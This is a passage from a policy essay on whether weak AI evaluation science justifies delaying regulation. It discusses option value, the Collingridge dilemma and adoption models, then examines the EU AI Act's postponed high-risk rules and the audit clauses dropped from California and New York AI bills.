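| Waits for a poor test (s = 0.6, f = 0.3) | 4.8 | −2.4 |
| Waits, gets no test and passes the rule anyway | 4 | −16 |
| Never passes the rule | 0 | 0 |

With the cheaper rule, waiting for the good test is worth exactly as much as acting now, even though that test catches nine real dangers in ten. Waiting for the poor test gives up more than half the value. Poor tests today are therefore a reason to wait only if waiting will produce good ones, and the legislature has to be fairly confident that it will. If research would deliver the perfect test by succeeding and the poor test by failing, waiting beats acting now only when the chance of success is above 72%. If the delay loses more than 40% of the benefit, even a guaranteed perfect test is not worth waiting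 for.

The more expensive rule, by contrast, would lose 10 on average if adopted now, while waiting for the good test would gain 4.8. If only the poor test is coming, the legislature does best to drop the rule. Option value is therefore a strong argument against rushing into a costly rule to prevent an unlikely danger, but a much weaker one against a cheap precaution.

The example favors waiting by assuming that the legislature will pass the rule as soon as the test gives a warning. If opponents could block the rule half the time by then, waiting for the good test would be worth 5 instead of 10.

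### The Collingridge dilemma

Opponents of regulation may well be stronger by the time the tests improve. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that society can easily steer a technology only early on, when it knows too little about the harm to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes the other half of this *Collingridge dilemma*: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then, people have built businesses and habits around the technology and have reasons to defend it.

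People who want to wait point out that laws attract defenders in the same way. Dickinson and Frazier call statutes "sticky" because companies reorganise around them and some come to profit from them. California's flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard and helped spread flame-retardant chemicals whose harm to health emerged only later. National Law Review's *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (2025) adds that legislators defend old laws to protect their own reputations. It also warns that early rules could lock in today's methods and hinder safer ones.

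Inertia therefore supports both sides, because a legislature may be stuck with a bad rule if it acts early or a bad use of the technology if it acts late. The difficulty of undoing early rules favors waiting only if laws are harder to reverse than the technology and its effects. That may be true of an office chatbot, which a company can switch off, but it is false of a powerful model whose weights (the internal numbers that make it work) are already on thousands of private computers.

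Read literally, the dilemma would make all control of technology impossible, but *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a review of several decades of experience, finds that this extreme version is false. In the early 1970s, some biologists feared that experiments in recombinant DNA, which combine genetic material from different organisms, might release something catastrophic. Nobody could measure the risk. Researchers stopped the experiments under a moratorium while experts studied the risk, then resumed with stricter laboratory precautions. Control was strong enough to make up for limited knowledge, partly because the researchers were few and well connected and public funding gave governments leverage over them. The review places AI among technologies that are harder to manage because one name covers so many activities that a rule can easily restrict the wrong ones.

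Collingridge proposed ways for governments to avoid guessing between regulating early and regulating late, including choosing technologies that people can correct after a mistake and keeping alternatives available. Genus and Stirling complain that many who cite his dilemma neglect these remedies. A legislature can also make its own rules easier to correct with a *sunset clause*, which ends a rule on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Dickinson and Frazier recommend such clauses for any AI statute, though they doubt that legislators have the patience to use them well.

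In the worked example, making the rule easier to repeal could remove the advantage of waiting. Suppose the legislature passes the rule now, at a cost of 10, and a perfect test still arrives later. If the test shows no danger, the legislature repeals the rule and recovers a quarter of the cost. Acting now is then worth 10 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 12, the same as waiting for the perfect test.

### Two models of adopting a risky technology

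Economists have studied the closely related question of how fast a society should adopt AI when nobody knows whether it will prove harmful. In these models, society may have to delay adopting the technology, so a result that favours delay may be a reason to regulate sooner.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some industries that have switched cannot go back, and a more capable technology does more damage. Society learns about the risk just by watching, as each year without a disaster makes one a little less likely.

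In each industry, the best moment to switch comes when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × L

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever come, λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike if so, and η is the probability that the industry could not switch back. L is the total future loss from being unable to switch back, in today's money. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows, so more industries should switch. Adoption starts slowly, then usually accelerates.

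In their numerical example, the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 20%, it would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the industries that adopt the new technology cannot switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. A faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because a disaster would do more damage, while a short delay would lose little of the long-term benefit. Learning is also slow, since 20 years without a disaster would reduce its probability only from 20% to about 8%.

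Without regulation, companies would adopt the technology too soon, because they bear only part of any damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore favour taxing its use, or banning it in the most dangerous industries until a set date. A lawmaker who cites the need to learn more about AI as a reason not to regulate it draws the opposite conclusion.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, challenges the assumption that society learns about harms simply as time passes, which Gans calls "lab learning". The alternative is learning by doing, in which harm shows up only when people use the technology. In Gans's two-period model, wider adoption in the first period makes it more likely that any harm will come to light before the second.

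In an example with invented numbers, AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and there is a 40% chance that it also does damage of 3 in each. Full adoption in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so a cautious planner would refuse. But adoption also reveals whether AI is harmful. If it is, the planner withdraws it. If it is safe, which has a 60% chance, society gains another 1 in the second period. Counting that later gain at 90% of its value adds 0.54. The total is then 0.34, so the information gained justifies the expected loss in the first period.

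This reasoning depends on being able to withdraw the technology. When adoption is irreversible, Gans finds that an optimistic planner should adopt more slowly than if there were nothing to learn. A moderately pessimistic planner, who would otherwise have refused, may adopt a little to learn. If learning happens only in the laboratory, it never gives a reason to adopt faster.

The right model probably depends on the harm. Gans notes that laboratory tests can find the direct effects of AI but not what happens once people change their behaviour, for example when students stop making an effort because a chatbot can do their homework. But testers can measure an AI system's skill at breaking into computers before its release, and it would be reckless to learn about that skill by releasing the system to the public. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning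 and finds that limits on how quickly a company scales up a technology give the best guarantee against the worst case, even if the regulator does not know how the company learns or what it wants.

Even the argument for rapid adoption requires some law, because the planner in Gans's model notices the harm and can stop it. A government that receives no incident reports and cannot order a product's withdrawal can do neither, so its position is closer to the irreversible case even when the technology itself could be switched off. None of these models can set a date for a real statute because, as Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge, the numbers that go into them are hugely uncertain.

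### The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy

In political debate, people often argue for waiting by calling for evidence-based policy, which few want to be seen opposing. Casper and colleagues collect several examples. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the risks that AI adds to those of other computer systems. That year, the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that strong policy commitments should require a high standard of evidence for the risks they address.

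Casper and colleagues call evidence indispensable, but say that setting too high a standard for it can stop a government from taking the steps that would produce it. They separate *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they go about it. Limited understanding may justify postponing a ban on some use of AI, but it is a reason to require model registration or incident reporting, because these requirements produce the missing information. They acknowledge that this information may later lead to stricter rules, but reply that a democracy should not need protection from facts about the products it uses.

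Casper and colleagues also see a risk of the delaying tactic Freudenburg and colleagues described. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should do nothing about tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues print both statements beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing a California AI bill, and invite readers to guess which is which.

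The resemblance proves little, because an honest sceptic would use similar words. Testimony from inside the tobacco industry is better evidence. S. J. Green, head of research at British American Tobacco, helped organise its campaign of denial in the 1960s and 1970s. After breaking with the company, Green wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". *Social Control of Technological Risks* says that scientists had known the basic mechanism of climate change for more than a century, and that people with financial or ideological reasons to oppose controls largely manufactured the later controversy.

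These precedents show how much harm a long wait can do when the danger is real, but a list of disasters that people ignored leaves out the false alarms. *Social Control of Technological Risks* also describes fears that new particle accelerators might set off a reaction that destroyed the Earth. Experts assessed the risk, the experiments went ahead, and no such reaction occurred. Lawmakers cannot know in advance whether AI is a real danger or a false alarm, so these precedents cannot replace an estimate of the probability and the stakes.

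Casper and colleagues also criticise Bommasani's group because five of its 17 members had ties to companies that the article did not disclose. The article later gained a note that several authors had affiliations it did not list. But the two groups want many of the same things. In July 2025 the same 17 researchers, with three others, urged governments to encourage testing before release, make major AI companies disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They also suggested agreeing in advance how governments will respond to particular evidence, so that people who disagree about when it will appear can still settle on a response. People can therefore support evidence-based policy and still want some AI laws now.

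Dickinson and Frazier disagree more deeply, because they think lawmakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long. They would rather leave most AI harms to the courts. Judges already know how to deal with defective products, negligence and defamation, and lawsuits bring out facts that no legislature could have predicted. This is a good answer for harms that are small and frequent enough for courts to learn from, but a weak one for a catastrophe, because a lawsuit begins after the harm and no company could compensate for a large enough disaster. Dickinson and Frazier partly accept this, since they would allow narrow, temporary statutes for new risks that affect a whole system.

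Salib, who is also sceptical of most AI regulation, thinks people who reject a decent bill in the hope of a better one must show that the better one is likely to arrive. Otherwise they are choosing no law. Language models went from being curiosities to programming at an elite level in about four years, so a delay that seems short to a legislature can cover several generations of the technology.

Dickinson and Frazier also propose a *sunrise clause*, which keeps a law from taking effect until certain conditions exist, such as standardised measurements or an agency competent to use them. This can prevent empty enforcement, but without a final deadline, the clause lets anyone who can delay the tests delay the law as well.

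## The European Union's postponement of its high-risk rules

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws, proposed a sunrise clause for the most demanding part of the AI Act, its rules for high-risk systems. The rules were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies expected to follow were not ready. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, in which the member states' governments vote, dropped the clause and postponed the rules to fixed dates in 2027 and 2028. They cited the missing standards as a reason in the law itself. Whether weak measurement caused this delay depends on why the standards were late and whether lawmakers would have postponed the rules anyway.

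### How the rules rely on standards

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit assessment, education, border control or law enforcement. A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that requires an outside assessment under the European product-safety laws listed in Annex I.

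The company that puts such a system on the market, the *provider*, must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep logs and technical records, make human oversight possible, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act does not specify how accurate a system must be, and a single figure would make little sense for systems that range from exam marking to border control.

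European product law has left such details to standards since 1985. Legislators set only "essential requirements" and standards organisations fill in the technical content, as the European Commission explained in February 2026 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission starts the process with a formal request. It sent the request for AI to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. They had set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The committee's experts draft a text, anyone may comment during a public enquiry, and the national members vote. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From that day, if a provider follows the standard, officials must presume that its system meets the requirements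 the standard covers (a *presumption of conformity*).

Evaluation science enters the procedure through the Commission's check, which uses a checklist to assess whether the standard leaves room for arbitrary choices, and whether its tests are reproducible and can demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Many AI benchmarks would have difficulty meeting these criteria, since few of those reviewed by Bean and colleagues used any statistical test to compare results.

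Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider may prove compliance another way. But *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study based on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, calls the standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance. For example, according to the newsletter adamleonsmith, nearly all manufacturers covered by the EU's radio equipment law had to plan for expensive outside assessors instead of assessing themselves until standards for some of the law's cybersecurity duties arrived in 2025.

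As a fallback, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write *common specifications*, which can replace missing standards and carry the same presumption of conformity. The Commission can also issue guidance, which carries no such presumption. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission acknowledged the delay but said it was not planning common specifications at that stage. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate, and that it might fill the gaps with guidance in the meantime.

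### From the first request to the new dates

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act's final text was published. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated), the standards organisations missed the first deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 the Commission revised its request to fit the adopted Act and set a new deadline of August, which the organisations also missed. The schedule was tight regardless of the state of the science, because JTC 21 had the published Act for about nine months before the first deadline and the revised request for about two months before the second.

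In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed on an "exceptional package of measures", according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that the measures reduced the number of stages before publication and gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller drafting group. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus.

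The AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law that would change these dates and amend many other provisions of the Act. According to a briefing for members of the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), the rules would start six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available for Annex III systems, and twelve months after for Annex I systems. Without that confirmation, they would start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

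The Commission then missed its 2 February 2026 deadline to publish guidance on which systems count as high-risk, as Andrews reports in *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*. CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance* reports that it missed a second deadline for the same document. The Commission released a draft on 19 May 2026, according to Duball (2026) in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

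By then the political negotiations were almost over. The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026, and two parliamentary committees adopted theirs five days later by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. Both positions removed the link to standards and turned the Commission's latest possible dates into fixed ones. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* (2026) dates the agreement in principle to 7 May. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the law entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication. The original Annex III rules would have started six days later.

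### Why the standards were late

People close to the standards work blame procedure and disagreement at least as much as missing science. Soon after the Act was adopted in 2024, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, wrote that drafting was already slower than expected. Committee members struggled to agree on which new standards the Act required and what each should cover.

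ANEC (2025), which represents consumers in standard-setting and has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, gives a harsher account. Besides technical complexity, it describes a lack of understanding and "obfuscation" about how to draft standards, as well as "an inefficient management system". ANEC was campaigning against a postponement at the time, so it had a motive to blame people rather than the subject matter. That motive makes its admission that the subject is complex more credible. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suspected companies of deliberately slowing AI standards, but ANEC's complaint is too vague to confirm this because it does not name anyone who obfuscated.

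According to the adamleonsmith newsletter, the standards organisations also had limited resources, and few European standards committees have ever been as large or as varied as JTC 21, which makes consensus slow. The newsletter also identifies a gap in the science, because the Commission was asking for standards in areas "where there is no existing state of the art". But it lists earlier European standards that were late too, including a cement standard whose revision has been under way for more than a decade. Engineers have long known how to test cement, so a European standard can evidently stall for years even in a field where measurement is mature.

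The Commission's own review supports the same conclusion. In February 2025 about a dozen officials read all the draft AI standards. The main problems they found were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Missing tests may explain vague requirements, since an author with no test to specify will tend to write in generalities, but the other problems are drafting problems. The Commission also examined whether ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, could be used to meet the Act's quality management duty. It ruled this out because the standard and the Act have different aims and different concepts of risk, and better tests would not change these differences.

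Gaps in evaluation science should matter most for accuracy, robustness and bias, because a general standard has to cover very different uses. But part of the difficulty in these areas is choosing between measures. Suppose a recruitment tool screens 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 50 qualified applicants in group A and 20 in group B. A tool that made no errors would select exactly those 70 people, so it would select members of group A two and a half times as often as members of group B. If a standard required equal selection rates and the employer still wanted 70 people, the tool would have to select 35 from each group, rejecting 15 qualified applicants from group A and accepting 15 unqualified ones from group B. Anyone can compute both error rates and selection rates exactly, but the committee still has to agree on which of them a fair system must equalise, and it cannot settle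 that through research on testing.

Robustness is closer to a true gap in the science. A hospital needs to know whether a diagnostic system that did well on one set of patients will do well on others, but, as Stanovsky and colleagues complain, no causal theory links a deep-learning model's test results to untested cases. Testing the system on a fresh sample of local patients would help, but this would have to be repeated at each new site, whereas a provider wants to show compliance once, before it sells the product.

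Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these causes contributed, because JTC 21 works largely in private. Working documents stay within the participating organisations, and a code of conduct bars participants from revealing who said what without consent. The committee's survey of its own experts, begun in March 2025, found that more than half came from civil society groups, public authorities or academia, or were independent. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the European Ombudsman's inquiry, says that a few large companies dominate the process. Both may be right, since a head count doesn't show who writes the text. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November without finding maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability in the adoption*, 2026), but two days later asked the Commission for more openness (*Commission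 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The Commission now also proposes to replace the regulation that has set the general rules for writing European standards since 2012 (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

### Which standards exist now

Only one standard for high-risk systems has completed the whole procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard sets requirements for how AI providers define, run and maintain a quality management system. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that it was adopted on 12 July 2026, with effect as a harmonised standard from 14 October. The European Parliamentary Research Service said all the others were still under development that month.

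Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives a more detailed picture for July:

| Subject of the standard | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | National members had approved it |
| Computer vision | Public enquiry over, with comments under review before a new vote |
| Risk management, cybersecurity, logging | Public enquiry under way |
| Bias, data quality | With the Commission, and public enquiry expected in September |

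Weak measurement seems to explain part of this order. The finished standard, on quality management, deals with how a company organises itself, while the standard on bias was among the furthest behind. But the computer vision standard, which presumably relies on performance tests, was ahead of the logging standard, which should need few. The quality management standard also came out almost a year after the August 2025 deadline, although a company can set up such a system without any validated test of how a model behaves, so poor tests were probably not the only obstacle.

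### The dispute over waiting for them

Industry groups mostly wanted more time, but they disagreed about how to set the start date. Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecommunications companies, asked for the rules to start one year after the standards were in place. SME United, which represents small businesses, also wanted the date linked to standards and official guidance. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for fixed deadlines of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and those dates became law.

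Their best argument is legal certainty. Without a standard, a provider has to devise its own proof that a system is robust enough and hope that each country's authority accepts it. A large company can pay lawyers and testers to prepare for different decisions, but a small one may have to guess. In the Commission's consultation in autumn 2025, small and medium-sized firms preferred tools, guidance and simpler compliance to changes in the law, as one would expect if the missing standards were really their problem.

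ANEC replied that harmonised standards "are not a precondition for legal obligations", because nobody has to use them. It argued that the Act's principles and duties were clear enough for companies to start work, and that companies already operate in fields where standards change. It also feared that a delay would set a precedent for technical committees to stall a law. ANEC is right about the legal position, and its argument is strong for duties such as keeping logs or technical records, but it is weaker for accuracy and robustness, where the missing standard would have defined what counts as enough.

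Lawmakers could have let record-keeping start in 2026, but they postponed all of these duties together. There is a practical case for this, because a company's technical records include its test results, and the company might have to redo those records once a testing standard arrived. Even so, a legislature worried only about immature tests would have had little reason to delay every duty.

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected to the delay and to several changes elsewhere in the omnibus, which it said went far beyond "targeted modification". Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl called the package "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". Opposition has continued since the law passed. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November 2026 to back full enforcement of the Act.

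Support for more time extended beyond the companies that would gain from it. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, trade unions and other groups, backed linking the start date to the standards. Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, considered the extension reasonable. The EU's data protection authorities supported the general aim of easing the Act's introduction but opposed some of the proposed cuts.

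### Did the missing standards cause the delay?

In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the omnibus's official title, lawmakers attribute the postponement to delays in producing standards, specifications and guidance and in setting up national authorities. These delays are a standards gap and a capacity gap, in the terms used earlier. Lawmakers say that keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs and put an effective start at risk. In the passages that justify the new dates, they do not say that scientists are unable to test AI systems.

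Member states had also been slow to designate authorities and the outside bodies that assess high-risk products. This was a separate cause of the delay, because even perfect tests would not have given a country inspectors to apply them.

The timing gives some support to the official explanation. The Joint Research Centre described the slow drafting in 2024, well before anyone proposed a postponement, so the Commission did not invent the problem to suit its proposal. The sunrise clause is better evidence, because a government that wanted delay for its own sake would have had little reason to offer an earlier start. Under that clause, if the Commission had confirmed on 2 January 2027 that the tools were ready, the Annex III rules would have started on 2 July, five months before the date now in force.

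Parliament and the Council then removed that possibility by fixing the dates. Because the Commission's version already had final deadlines, their change could not bring the rules forward and might lengthen the delay. Their reason was a reasonable one, since companies could not plan around a date that the Commission might announce with six months' notice. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* called the proposed timetable a "moving target", and Roccia, a European director at a privacy professionals' association, described the high-risk deadline as "clunky and uncertain" in *A view from Brussels*. The fixed dates therefore don't prove that standards were a pretext, though they do mean that even very fast progress by JTC 21 would no longer start the rules any sooner.

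The main rival explanation is the EU's campaign to simplify its laws. In February 2025, two months before the first deadline for the standards, the Commission announced that it would cut regulatory burdens to make Europe more competitive. The Polish government, then chairing the Council's meetings, made simpler digital rules a priority in June, and the heads of government asked for further "ambitious simplification packages" in October. The Commission would therefore have proposed something like the omnibus whether or not the standards were ready, although it would not have had to change the high-risk dates.

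Cost savings were also a factor in the postponement. According to Niestadt, the Commission estimated that its changes to the Act would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, including between €68 million and €204 million from the new timetable. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment, saying that the amendments were "technical in nature". Its own guidelines call for an assessment when a proposal is likely to have a major impact or when there is a choice between policy options. The postponement involved such a choice, since the Commission, the Council and industry groups all considered different start dates. The Commission could have used an assessment to weigh the savings against the protection that people lose during the delay.

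Another reason the unfinished standards don't fully explain the postponement is that the Commission chose not to write common specifications, the Act's remedy for this kind of gap. It preferred to let the committee finish because, it said, standards reflect consensus among industry and society. That preference was reasonable, and officials might have found the specifications just as hard to write, but it made a postponement harder to avoid. The guidance on which systems are high-risk was also late, even though writing it required legal interpretation and no model testing. The Commission may have felt less urgency once it had proposed to move the date.

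If JTC 21 had met its deadline of August 2025, the telecommunications companies would have had the year's notice they said they needed before the Act's Annex III rules were due to start in August 2026. Lawmakers might still have postponed the rules because of cost or the missing authorities, but they would have lost the argument that won support from outside industry. The missing standards were therefore probably an important contributing cause of the delay. The case that weak evaluation science contributed is thinner. The weak science made some of the standards harder to write, but the committee also lacked time and agreement, and even a standard that hardly depended on evaluation science was late.

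### Duties that lawmakers postponed and duties they weakened

The omnibus left most of the high-risk duties unchanged but postponed their start dates. It also changed parts of the Act that had never depended on a standard.

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Final law | Were missing standards the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the main high-risk duties | Linked to standards or other tools, with final deadlines | Fixed at those deadlines | In part |
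| Staff knowledge of AI ("AI literacy") | End the duty on companies | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any level | No |
| Registration of systems in a listed area that the provider judges not to be high-risk | End the duty for some systems | Keep it, with less information to submit | No |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | Six more months | Four more months | No |
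| AI in machinery | No change to the machinery law | Mostly moved from the AI Act to the machinery law | No |

The change to AI literacy accounted for €222.75 million, or just over half, of the estimated savings, more than the new timetable did. Lawmakers justified the AI literacy change by citing the burden on smaller companies. They also let all small and medium-sized providers use a simplified form of quality management that had been open only to the very smallest.

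The Commission wanted to remove the registration requirement for some systems, even though registration is a procedural duty that an official can check without testing anything. Civil society groups, the data protection authorities and European doctors objected, and Freshfields (2026) confirms that the proposal was dropped during the negotiations. The attempt shows that the Commission was pursuing cost cuts as a goal in themselves, apart from anything it was doing about the standards.

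Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which should leave fewer systems in the high-risk class. Under the new text, an AI feature that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience doesn't serve a safety function, even inside a regulated product, though a component whose failure would endanger people still counts. Machinery makers gained more, because the final text regulates AI in machinery through that sector's own safety law. Several business organisations had asked for this approach in March 2026 for sectors that have such laws. The Commission must add requirements matching the high-risk rules to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028, and whether protection falls will depend on how closely they match.

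Some amendments have the opposite effect. Lawmakers added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. They also allowed more companies to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. BEUC opposed the Commission's version on privacy grounds, and the Council restored a condition that such processing be strictly necessary. Without such data, a company often cannot tell whether its system treats groups differently, so allowing its use is one of the few changes that could directly improve measurement.

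The postponement can also exempt a system permanently. The high-risk rules do not apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. The omnibus clarifies that selling one unit before the start date also exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that first sells a recruitment tool to a private employer in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it after the rules start in December without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Under the original timetable, the tool would have had to comply from its first sale.

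## Audit requirements in California, New York and Illinois

In California, the dispute over poor tests began while legislators were still deciding whether to pass a law, whereas the European Union postponed one it had already passed. The dispute centred on SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, such as helping someone create a biological weapon, and to take reasonable steps to reduce any danger they found. From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance.

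### Lofgren and Wiener on whether to wait

Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, then the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024 that AI safety science was "still in its infancy" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She objected that the bill relied on guidance from industry and the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that did not yet exist. She also objected that there were no standardised evaluations that would let a developer say with confidence whether its model could cause a "critical harm". She urged the legislature to put the bill aside "for further study and consideration".

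Wiener replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He pointed out that NIST had just issued a detailed draft on the misuse of powerful models, and that the largest developers had already promised the White House and an international summit in Seoul that they would run such tests. The bill referred to outside standards so that its requirements could change as the field did. He wrote that if legislators waited for completely clear standards, "the result will be to never enact any legislation at all".

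Wiener's "never" is too strong, because Lofgren did not ask for complete clarity. But she didn't name a test, standard or date that would satisfy her, so her request had the same weakness as a sunrise clause without a final deadline.

Each had a point. The guidance was still a draft, and a company that followed it in good faith could not be sure a court would agree it had done enough. But the bill did not depend on NIST alone. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes an early version that also pointed developers to the testing procedures of comparable companies, practices generally recognised by academic and non-profit experts, and the work of standards bodies. The bill left the details to others, but developers would have had to test their models and take reasonable steps even if NIST had published nothing. This was deliberate. When Senator Scott Wiener introduced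 the bill in February 2024, his office said it would help write into law the best practices of a new federal consortium on AI measurement.

There is some reason to think Lofgren's concern about the tests was sincere. She had helped write one of the first federal AI laws, and she backed the parts of SB 1047 that needed no safety test, such as whistleblower protection, as we would expect from someone who objected to the tests and not to regulation itself. But she also wrote in her letter that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers, would discourage companies from releasing models openly, and might drive businesses out of California. After the veto she praised the decision and added that AI was a matter for the federal government, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). Better tests would not have answered that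 objection. Weak measurement was probably one of several reasons for her opposition.

Two days after the letter, the state's main business lobby repeated her argument in CalChamber Alert's *CalChamber, Tech Experts, Leading Calif. Democrat Oppose AI Bill* (2024). A group of House members then wrote that methods for understanding and regulating AI were in their infancy (San Francisco Chronicle, 2024). Because the later statements used nearly the same words as the first, they add little independent evidence about what persuaded anyone.

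### Newsom's reasons for the veto

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because it selected models by their cost and computing power when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large one. He added that it might hold back innovation in a state with 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and that it was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

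Newsom denied wanting to wait for a disaster. He agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols and accepted that California might have to act without Congress. But he wanted a law based on "empirical evidence and science", and mentioned studies by the federal AI safety institute and his own agencies.

Only this last complaint is about measurement, and it concerns which systems are dangerous. Newsom did not mention the audit clause or say that auditors would be unable to check compliance. With better evidence, he might have known which small models to cover, but he would still have been concerned about innovation.

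In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom faulted the bill in his veto message because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Both criticisms can be true, because a bill can cover too few models and demand too much of those it covers. One of the bill's sponsoring groups blamed the influence of "the deep pocketed tech industry". Nothing in the veto message confirms or rules out that influence.

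A year later Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's lighter replacement, which also singles out the developers of the most advanced and expensive models. His objection to targeting large models was therefore not enough on its own to make him reject a bill. In the meantime he had commissioned an expert panel, whose draft report recommended that an independent outside party evaluate advanced models, as LAist reported. SB 53 still became law without an audit requirement.

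### The clause that kept disappearing

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to report on whether they were following their own safety protocols. The auditor would have had access to any material reasonably necessary for the job, and the state's Attorney General would have received the results. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July 2026, records similar clauses in other bills. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, which covers the same kind of developer as SB 53, also contained a similar requirement.

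| Bill | Subject | Audit clause in an earlier version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The most advanced models | Yearly outside audit of compliance with the developer's own protocol | Became law in 2025 without the clause |
| SB 243 (California) | Companion chatbots | Regular outside audits, with a public summary | Became law in 2025 without the clause |
| SB 503 (California) | Biased AI in health care | Outside audits, with a public summary | Lost the clause, and was still pending in July 2026 |
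| AB 1064 (California) | Companion chatbots for children | Regular outside audits, with access to all necessary documents | Lost the clause, and Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The most advanced models | Yearly outside audit of compliance | Became law in December 2025 without the clause |

The legislatures diluted these bills, in the sense used earlier, by removing the outside auditor who would have checked compliance while keeping other duties, such as publishing a safety framework. SB 53 partly leaves the question of audits open, because it directs California's technology department to recommend updates to the law every year, according to the Governor of California (2025).

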